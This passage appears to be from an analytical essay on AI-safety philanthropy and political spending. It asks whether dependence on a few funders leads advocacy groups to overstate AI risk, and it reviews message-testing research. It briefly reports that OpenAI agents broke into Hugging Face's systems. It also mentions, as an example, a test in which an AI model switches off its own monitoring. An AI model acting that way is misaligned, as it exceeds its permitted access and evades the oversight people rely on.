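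*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that supporters of AI safety and regulation had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The total covers groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million with the backing of tech workers.

On the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter regulation. It started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had taken in no new donations in the previous quarter, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported. (They write for Transformer, which is a Tarbell project and so shares donors with the safety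 movement.)

The safety side's $48 million is not directly comparable with the industry's $28.4 million, because the first figure covers a whole movement and the second a single network. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally of Federal Election Commission filings, applies the same rules to both sides and shows that the industry spent more.

| What the figure covers | Stronger AI rules | Lighter AI rules |
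|---|---|---|
| Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October (Curi) | $48M | – |
| Leading the Future's network, to mid-October (Hashim and Irwin) | – | $28.4M |
| Gifts to campaigns and spending for or against candidates, to November 11 (PaidForPolitics) | $26.8M | $36.0M |
| Gifts to other political committees (PaidForPolitics) | $4.3M | $47.0M |

The last row is easy to misread because Leading the Future spends nothing on candidates under its own name. Its affiliates Think Big and American Mission account for the whole $36.0 million. Much of the $47.0 million is presumably the same money on its way to them, so adding the two figures would repeat the mistake of counting transfers as spending. PaidForPolitics lists $2.4 million from the committees of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic separately because those companies don't all want the same rules.

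Whichever count is right, the two sides are similar in size, and cryptocurrency companies spend far more than either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the elections, $170 million of it from crypto.

The bigger spender did not always win. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI bill, lost a New York primary even though the safety side spent $15.0 million supporting him, against $8.2 million from Leading the Future's side. In the general election, the AI super PACs lost their largest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

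Some of the funding for advocates of stronger AI regulation comes from within the AI industry. Public First, the main super PAC network for stronger regulation, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but if that money covers staff and research the nonprofit would have paid for anyway, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on politics.

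Disclosure is patchy on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Guardrails Alliance has a 501(c)(4) arm, and such groups generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

### Depending on one donor

Coefficient's $168 million in 2024 was between about 22% and 37% of all philanthropic money for AI safety, if its comparison with climate giving is right. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share of tracked funding since 2017 at 30% to 40%. The share has probably grown. If other donors' combined giving had stayed at the middle of its estimated 2024 range, $1 billion from Coefficient would now be about 70% of the total. The real share is likely lower because other donors have also increased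 their giving, but few charitable fields depend this much on one couple's fortune.

Redwood's revenue, for example, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it drew on savings to cover $2.9 million of spending. Its tax filing does not explain the drop, which could reflect the timing of large grants. Coefficient awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025 and, in 2026, the further $70 million or more. The new grant is worth about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. An organisation that hires to match such a grant will find it very hard to shrink again.

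Rejected applicants have few other funders to turn to. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project to which Coefficient Giving refused $1 million, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder isn't a neutral source, but Coefficient made a similar point in its 2025 appeal, where it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and said that others could correct its blind spots.

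Good Ventures also declines to fund some kinds of work. Coefficient gives the example of certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit the foundation. Policy groups often have their own reasons to want other donors. For example, a European think tank looks less credible in Brussels if an American billionaire funds it. Many of Coefficient's best grantees want less than half their money to come from any one source. A group that enforces this limit must raise about a dollar elsewhere before it can accept another from Good Ventures, so outside donations are unusually valuable to it.

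GiveWell, the charity evaluator, has a stricter version of this rule. Coefficient and Good Ventures together may cover at most 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell could therefore carry on without their funding, which the Center for AI Safety could not have done in 2023.

Limits like these protect a group from one donor's change of mind, but they do much less about opinions that all its donors share. A group that gets a quarter of its income from each of four funders is financially safer than a group with one, but if all four believe that AI is the most pressing problem, it still has to please people who believe that. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the sector to a small set of donors and a close-knit intellectual culture, which other scholars have called a "near-monoculture". They add that some of the dangers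 may appear only in the future, so nobody can yet check which projects worked, and donors have to rely more on their own judgement than donors to most charities do.

### Who checks the grant-makers?

Grant-makers in such a small field often know the people who apply to them. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argued that ruling out grants to acquaintances would mean missing some of the best opportunities. It instead required investigators to declare relevant relationships internally.

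Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* is more detailed. Each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and updates it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend a remedy, from telling the other approvers to removing the investigator from the case. Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 and may not trade shares on a restricted list. They get little encouragement to join grantees' boards.

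These are reasonable defences against favouritism. A programme officer who wants to fund a former flatmate has to tell someone who can stop it. But the lists are internal, so outsiders have to trust that the lawyers apply the rules well. The policy also defines a conflict as a clash between someone's private interests and their duties. An investigator who sincerely believes that AI will soon endanger everyone may prefer applicants who agree, but wouldn't have to declare that belief because it isn't a private interest.

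The hardest case is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has affected Coefficient's grants, but says there is no safeguard to prevent it from doing so. This goes too far, since the conflict policy is a limited safeguard. However, the policy covers Coefficient's current staff and does little about the lasting influence of a founder who has left.

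Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants in its databases, but makes exceptions where publicity could put someone at risk, such as people working in sensitive political or legal settings. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* likewise described deciding whether to publish each grant after approving it. A total based on the databases will therefore be too low because it misses some grants, whereas counting transfers twice would make it too high.

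Grantees have a lot of freedom. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default, although the law requires them for some grants, including those that involve lobbying. Investigators usually ask for updates about every six months. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves the acknowledgement of its funding in research papers to each field's norms. Academic journals usually require authors to list their funders, but there is no equivalent rule for campaign videos or newspaper columns. When a grant runs out, an investigator reviews past progress before recommending another, so even grantees with no reports to write have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with Coefficient.

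### Turning money down

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has gone further than most to protect its independence. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it has moved away from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor got about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that METR's later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations that are not among the field's usual funders.

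An organisation that refuses AI companies' money still needs their cooperation. METR can examine an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees, and a company that disliked METR's findings could refuse next time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood, who worked on its premises for six days. OpenAI chose whom to invite, and investigators without that access could not have done the job as well.

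Siméon Campos, one of the two scholars who described the sector's culture, founded SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but has lowered its score three times. The downgrades are good evidence that the funding doesn't buy favourable ratings, though they can't show what the scores would have been with a different funder. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy that would help readers judge.

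## How could dependence on funders lead an organisation to overstate urgency?

A group that gets half its income from one donor has an obvious reason to please that donor. If the group publishes an exaggerated warning, the person who wrote it may be lying, may believe every word, or may have the job only because a funder liked what they already believed. A rule against false statements would stop only the writers who are lying, because the others believe what they write.

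### Deliberate exaggeration

A director who privately puts the risk at 5% could tell donors it is 50%. This would probably do little to persuade the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, because its investigators already think AI is dangerous. An applicant gains much more by exaggerating how well its own project will work.

Small donors and the public know less, so a director could more easily persuade them with a false number. But colleagues who had heard the director's real estimate would still have to keep quiet about it.

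A campaigner takes less risk by misleading people with true statements than with false ones. Zócalo Public Square describes how the tobacco industry could change what people believed about the science without influencing any scientists. Even genuine, independent and very good studies could mislead people who saw only the fraction that suited the industry. PauseAI's plane comparison is a mild case of this selective presentation, because PauseAI also prints the less alarming median.

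### Selection by funders

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and 100 research groups each estimate it honestly. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 2% and 8%, and the average is correct. A funder then backs the ten groups with the highest estimates.

The top tenth of a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations above the middle. The average estimate among the funded groups is therefore:

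5% + (1.75 × 3 points) ≈ 10%

A journalist who calls only the funded groups will report double the true risk, though nobody lied.

Few funders would choose so crudely. If the funder instead scores groups on quality, and its scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the groups' estimates, the funded average is about 6.6%. The distortion also shrinks when the groups' estimates are closer together. With a standard deviation of 1 point, even the crude funder's average is below 7%. But estimates of AI risk differ widely, as PauseAI's range of 2% to 97% shows.

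The example assumes that the groups' estimates differ only because of error. If the groups with high estimates had better evidence, a funder who backed them would bring the public closer to the truth. In real life nobody knows the true figure, so an outsider sees only the 10% and can't tell whether the funder backed groups with larger errors or better evidence.

Something similar happened in medicine, with terrible results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) recounts a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began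 testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and his views were the same as before he received it.

In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had corrupted them.

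To rule out unconscious corruption, Holman and Bruner also simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs money cannot affect. The researchers use slightly different methods, some of which are more likely to make the worse treatment look better. A company pays the researchers who use those methods to run extra experiments. Their results then influence colleagues more, and they train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. Even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment. The company could select researchers this way only because their methods differed.

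Adding an independent funder made matters worse when that funder rewarded productivity, because the researchers the company favoured were already the most productive. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) dropped the assumption that the company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. In this version, the company learned from each round of results but could still push researchers towards the wrong conclusion. A funder who chose projects at random seemed to counteract the effect.

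Coefficient Giving has no drug to sell, so the comparison is unfair in one respect. But in the simulation, the funder only has to prefer certain methods, for whatever reason. A funder who sincerely thinks the risk is high will tend to find high estimates better argued. The new donors Coefficient hopes for will correct fewer of its blind spots if they choose grantees by track record, because Coefficient's own grants paid for much of that record.

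Selection also starts before anyone applies for a grant. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a fellow forecaster who says that people who think the case for AI risk is nonsense rarely spend years arguing about it. They do something else, while the people it persuaded stay and improve it. The forecaster compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time opponents and so have an answer ready for most objections, whether or not God exists. Defenders of evolution, who were right, had similarly ready answers for creationists.

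One commenter replied that people have argued about AI risk for so long that few important objections can remain undiscovered. That should reassure readers with time to work through the arguments, but most people have to judge by which side seems to be winning. The selection effect was a reason to distrust estimates of 80%, but Sempere still put the chance of doom at around 10%, which most people would consider an enormous risk.

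### Sincere belief with a motive behind it

People can also persuade themselves that a problem is more urgent than it is. Suppose an employee of an AI safety group meets five arguments that AI is very dangerous and five that it isn't, and two on each side contain a mistake that an afternoon's work would reveal. If the employee checks only the unwelcome arguments, all five arguments for danger survive, but only three against it do. The employee hasn't lied and may feel unusually well informed.

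A salary could make reassuring arguments unwelcome, but so could a desire for significance. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, an essay by a former believer with a background in mathematics and computer science, describes a career that already offered wealth, fun and respect. "The only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance," the writer says, and work on existential risk promised it. Taking away a grant would not have removed this bias, and an unpaid PauseAI volunteer could have it as easily as a well-paid researcher.

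Friends also influence how people judge AI risk. Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety groups are based, often come to think the risk is higher, and suspects social pressure. They may also have learned from the experts there. Grants can strengthen either influence by paying for the offices and workshops where people meet.

Sincere belief and deliberate persuasion can go together. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, wrote after leaving that the workshops had a usually hidden purpose of making people scared about AI risk and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. This is one person's account, from a Facebook thread that Sempere quotes. If it is accurate, the organisers hid their purpose from participants but may well have believed in the danger.

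### Competition for attention

Newspaper space and readers' patience are both limited. In a 1988 paper on how social problems rise and fall, Hilgartner and Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. A problem needs sustained drama to keep the public's attention. Nisbet (2006) similarly attributes cycles of media attention partly to journalists' need for a story and competition from other issues.

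A group that warns about AI competes for news coverage with wars and elections, and with other groups that warn about AI. If a reporter has room for one quotation, the group that says AI "could" kill everyone may lose out to the one that says it "will". The cautious group may drop the "could" next time. Even if it keeps the word, readers will mostly see the stronger quotations.

Funders can also pay for attention directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their content in that period to AI's impact on society. Workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, and creators did not have to predict extinction or reach any other set conclusion. But people who hear about a subject every day may still come to think it urgent.

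Groups can compete for funding without exaggerating. Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, expected organisations with similar goals to compete harder as money became scarcer. Their example was the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, which tried to stop its former legal arm from using its initials because donors kept confusing the two. The quarrel grew bitter while funding for civil rights was falling. But they also expected groups to specialise in lawsuits, lobbying or protest, which gives supporters a reason to donate to more than one. AI groups have specialised to some extent, with METR testing models, ControlAI lobbying and PauseAI organising protests.

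On this theory, the rapid growth in Coefficient's giving since 2024 should have eased competition for grants. But it may have increased competition for headlines, because public attention is harder to expand than funding.

### The wish to survive

An organisation with staff and a lease has reasons to carry on that are unrelated to its cause. AcaWiki's *The trend of social movements in America* summarises a 1973 paper in which McCarthy and Zald argued that professional staff with outside funding were taking over much of the work of social movements. They suggested that a movement with more money and staff will find more grievances to work on. 80,000 Hours' addition of AI-enabled power grabs to its list in 2025 would fit this pattern, but it would fit equally well with researchers noticing new dangers because AI had improved.

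An organisation can continue after its original problem is solved without exaggerating that problem. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis raised money to fight polio, and when the vaccines worked, it turned to birth defects, so it didn't need to pretend that polio was still spreading.

Needing donations to survive also influences what an organisation has reason to exaggerate. Donors won't give if they think the danger is tiny or that nothing can stop it. The ideal fundraising message is that catastrophe is likely and close but that money can still prevent it. If funding distorts what AI groups tell people, it should therefore make them too optimistic about their own projects as well as too gloomy about AI. Their promises of progress would then need as much scrutiny as their forecasts of extinction.

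The need to survive may even make a group more cautious. In 1966, Zald and Ash described a classical theory, derived from the sociologists Max Weber and Robert Michels, in which a movement's organisation grows more conservative as it becomes established and puts its own upkeep ahead of its goals. They thought this often happened but was not inevitable.

### Pressure to sound milder

Funders often prefer moderate organisations. The University of Wisconsin's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides, summarises a 1986 study by Jenkins and Eckert, who compared newspaper records of American civil rights protests with data on funding. They found that outside money arrived after the protests had begun, went mostly to the more moderate organisations and steered the movement in a moderate direction, though some funders knowingly supported militants. The slides also cover a 1984 study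 by Haines, who concluded that militant groups had increased the funding of moderate ones. If AI philanthropy works the same way, a moderate organisation could receive more funding because another group makes alarming claims, without changing its own message.

None of Coefficient's large grants in 2026 went to MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI, as one would expect if Coefficient preferred moderate language. But it may equally have preferred research to campaigning, or thought the three groups' plans were unlikely to work.

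Groups that need access also have to be careful about what they say. METR needs AI companies' cooperation to do its tests, and a think tank that wants to brief ministers has to avoid seeming hysterical. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. The essay suggests that listeners take the danger less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed to mention it. This advice makes sense only if some people in AI policy are holding back. Still, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction so high that they may mistake sincerely moderate views for timidity.

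The need to protect a reputation for accuracy also discourages exaggeration, but much more for dates than for probabilities. A group that predicts superintelligence by 2027 will look foolish in 2028 if it hasn't arrived, but nobody will be able to show by then that a 30% chance of extinction this century was too high. In its briefings, MIRI became more certain of extinction and less certain of when it would happen. This is roughly the change that such an incentive would produce, though MIRI may simply have changed its mind on both points.

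### What is an interested warning worth?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from a warning:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would warn the public 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning therefore multiplies the odds by 9, raising the listener's estimate to 50%.

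A campaigner whose salary depends on the danger would warn people 99% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. The warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.1, which raises a listener's estimate from 10% to about 11%. The campaigner is even more likely than the expert to warn people about a real danger, but the warning is weak evidence because the campaigner would usually give it anyway.

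The listener would learn much more from an all-clear by the same campaigner. The campaigner would give an all-clear 1% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the listener's estimate of the probability of danger would fall from 10% to about 1%. This is why people rightly pay attention when an organisation makes an admission that could cost it money.

The biased warning leaves the listener's estimate at 11%, no lower than before. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the danger is imaginary just because campaigners would say this anyway. An uninformative warning is a reason to rely on the other evidence.

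Additional speakers add evidence only if they form their views independently. Ten campaigners with the same bias but independent judgement would together raise the listener's estimate to about 22%, but it stays at 11% if nine of them are repeating the tenth. If most groups in a field share a few donors and a close-knit culture, the estimate should probably be closer to 11% than the field's long lists of signatories suggest.

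Suspicion also makes honest speakers less persuasive. If the listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be the independent expert or the campaigner, the warning raises the estimate to only 17%, compared with 50% for a speaker known to be independent. An honest organisation can therefore gain a lot by publishing its donors' names and turning some donors down.

Audiences may not discount self-interested claims as much as they should. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants playing researchers could manipulate the choice of sample to get a favourable result, and an evaluator then decided whether to approve it. In theory, this power should sometimes hurt researchers, because a suspicious evaluator would allow for it, but in the experiment the researchers always benefited.

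All of this applies to testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word, rather than to arguments that other people can check. If a safety researcher publishes a test in which an AI model switches off its own monitoring, another laboratory can repeat the test, and the result won't depend on who paid the researcher. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods can't make superintelligence safe, and a critic who wants to refute them has to find a faulty step in their reasoning. Knowing that they have a motive is a good reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Trying to refute a claim by pointing to its origin is known as the genetic fallacy.

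Most readers can't rerun experiments, and much of the case for AI risk rests on judgement. A financial motive should give readers almost no reason to doubt a result that several laboratories have repeated, but considerable reason to doubt a bare estimate such as MIRI's "upward of 90%". Long arguments with many debatable steps fall in between. Even if each argument is sound, the collection can mislead if nobody has funded an equally thorough search for arguments on the other side.

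### What one should observe

Each mechanism should leave evidence that an outsider could look for, at least in principle.

| Mechanism | What one should observe |
|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Staff give lower estimates in private than in public. Fundraising appeals are more alarming than the same group's technical papers. |
| Selection by funders | Staff held their views before the grant and keep them if the funder leaves. Equally expert people without funding give lower estimates. |
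| Sincere but motivated belief | Private and public estimates match, but both rise after people join the field and fall after they leave. Staff check reassuring results more harshly than worrying ones. |
| Competition for attention | Headlines and quotations are stronger than the text beneath them. Language escalates when other news is crowding AI out. |
| Wish to survive | Groups almost never announce that a danger has shrunk. They add new dangers as old ones fade, and they overrate their own projects. |
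| Pressure to sound milder | People speak more strongly in private or after leaving a policy job. Groups with endowments are blunter than those that need access or new grants. |

Several of these patterns would also appear if the groups were right about the urgency. AI has improved quickly since 2023, so an honest organisation would have become more worried at about the same time as its income rose. The most useful cases for telling the two explanations apart are those in which funding and evidence of risk change in opposite directions, such as when a group loses its main donor just as a new model behaves alarmingly, or wins a large grant shortly after a reassuring result.

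## Does alarming language bring in support and money?

Campaigners have a selfish reason to exaggerate only if exaggeration works, or if they think it does. Critics usually assume that exaggeration works. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by showing people a frightening text and then asking for their opinions. Far fewer have measured what people do next, and there is hardly any evidence about what makes wealthy donors give.

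### What frightening texts do to opinions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

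The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Even after reading them, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the everyday harms than a catastrophe.

Longer texts may affect readers more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the statistical evidence for that shift was overwhelming. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, although the questions on testing differed before and after, which may explain part of the change. The evidence on whether they became more afraid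 of losing control of AI, the danger that most worries the campaigners, was inconclusive.

The largest shift was in a self-selected audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people there estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

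People can believe that AI is dangerous and still care more about other issues. In an October 2025 poll, 53% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. An AI researcher's public resignation in September 2026 set off a new wave of worry, yet two months later Wiblin still thought that AI "isn't yet extremely important" to the majorities who want it developed more carefully (*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 2026).

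### From worry to action

The best evidence on whether frightened people act comes from research on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. Participants then rated their climate beliefs and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

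The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other of the eleven methods. But it reduced the number of trees people earned through a task that took more effort than sharing. Fatigue may explain some of this reduction, because the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, some of the methods still had a negative effect.

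The message reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, though even sceptics became more willing to share it. A campaigner who judged the message only by how far it spread would have missed this loss of support.

Health campaigners have used fear for much longer, and researchers still disagree about whether it works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers it ineffective. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, haven't settled the matter. One, cited in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, found that fear appeals had positive effects on health behaviour. Another, cited in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, covered 93 studies and 21,656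 participants and found that messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the consequences of failing to prevent it. Both could be right, since a frightening message may work better than no message but less well than a hopeful one.

Here too, the evidence is thinner for harder actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version made no difference.

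The extended parallel process model, a widely used theory, offers one explanation for the mixed results. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains it, people who feel threatened act on the danger if they believe a remedy exists and that they can use it. Otherwise they manage their fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. The theory therefore suggests that alarming messages will work better for vaccination, where one appointment deals with the threat, than for superintelligence, which nobody can protect their own family from with so little effort. Wiblin's essay, which offers seven projects to readers who feel powerless, is the kind of message the theory recommends.

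### Extinction compared with jobs, children and data centres

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind even those about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little reason to want this result, though they were already arguing for messages about everyday harms.

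A British trial had a similar result. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, so the finding does not support appeals to fear.

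Both tests compare AI harms with one another, so they show that extinction is a weaker theme than the alternatives, but not that it puts people off.

People's behaviour outside experiments seems to fit these findings. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison overstates the petition's relative support. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

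Still, people are poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 field trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that reached 350,000 people on Facebook. When the researchers asked people what sort of climate message would motivate them, they said a gentle and polite one. In the trial, urgent messages did better, as did pictures of local floods and telling people what to do instead of asking them. A test like the American one, in which participants choose the most compelling message, could underestimate the effect of alarming language for the same reason. But the trial's results may not carry over to AI, because the floods were local and extinction by superintelligence is far removed from people's everyday experience.

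Warnings about extinction may be more persuasive at the end of a message than at the beginning. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to American conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), speakers in the most persuasive sequence began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussed the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe.

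If these results are right, a group that cared only about public support would talk mostly about jobs, children and electricity bills. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI lead with extinction anyway, which suggests either that they believe it or that they misjudge their audience. Incentives depend on what campaigners think will bring in support and money, and before late 2025 they had almost no message tests to consult, so how they respond to the new results will be informative about their motives. The Future of Life Institute's declaration of March 2026, which led with companies replacing people, is already close to the messages that did best in the tests.

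### Legislators

Alarm seems to have worked better on politicians, though nobody has run an experiment on them comparable to those on the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. That is impressive for three people, but Britain's AI bill has stalled despite this support. There was also no comparison group that heard about job losses instead, the politicians who agreed may have been sympathetic already, and a public statement is easy to make.

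Other legislators have reacted against the language. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did not rule out a catastrophe, though.

Politicians also watch voters, who may favour regulation without being frightened into it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, mandatory safety standards were more popular than every alternative offered, including no regulation and a ban. Support for oversight held up when the pollsters changed the wording of the questions. If that is typical, alarming language adds little to the number of people who favour regulation. It could still make some of them care enough to change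 their vote, a motivation Wiblin thinks is missing.

### Large donors

None of these experiments involved large donors, although the accusation about money is mainly about them. A researcher can send two versions of an appeal to thousands of small donors and compare the donations. This would be hard to do with large donors, because the field gets much of its money from one couple's foundation and there are too few others to randomise.

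Small donors can't easily replace wealthy ones. If each of the 300 people at PauseAI's London protest gave $100, the group would raise $30,000. That is less than the $52,750 that Social Change Lab requested for its research on mobilising people, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million is over 2,000 times as large. Alarming language that wins over the public therefore brings in large sums only if it also impresses a few wealthy people or their advisers.

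The Harvard event weakly suggests how the specialists who advise large donors might respond. They resemble its self-described experts more than its newcomers, and none of those experts became more worried. Coefficient Giving's large grants of 2026 also suggest that alarming language may not win over such people, since the most alarming groups received none of them. Warnings may still have brought in money earlier. Coefficient's founders and donors had to become convinced of the danger at some point, and arguments about catastrophe presumably helped.

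Applicants for funding still appeal to urgency. Social Change Lab told potential donors that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance, and that campaigners needed answers "before crucial pathways become locked in". It stood to gain from both claims. But if the first was true, the field's donors had been paying for public campaigns with very little idea of which messages worked.

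### Does AI risk take attention from other problems?

A related charge is that talk of extinction draws so much attention that it crowds out other concerns about AI. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them). Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this charge. The table shows how reading headlines about survival changed people's ratings of AI's present harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

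| Rating of present harms | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
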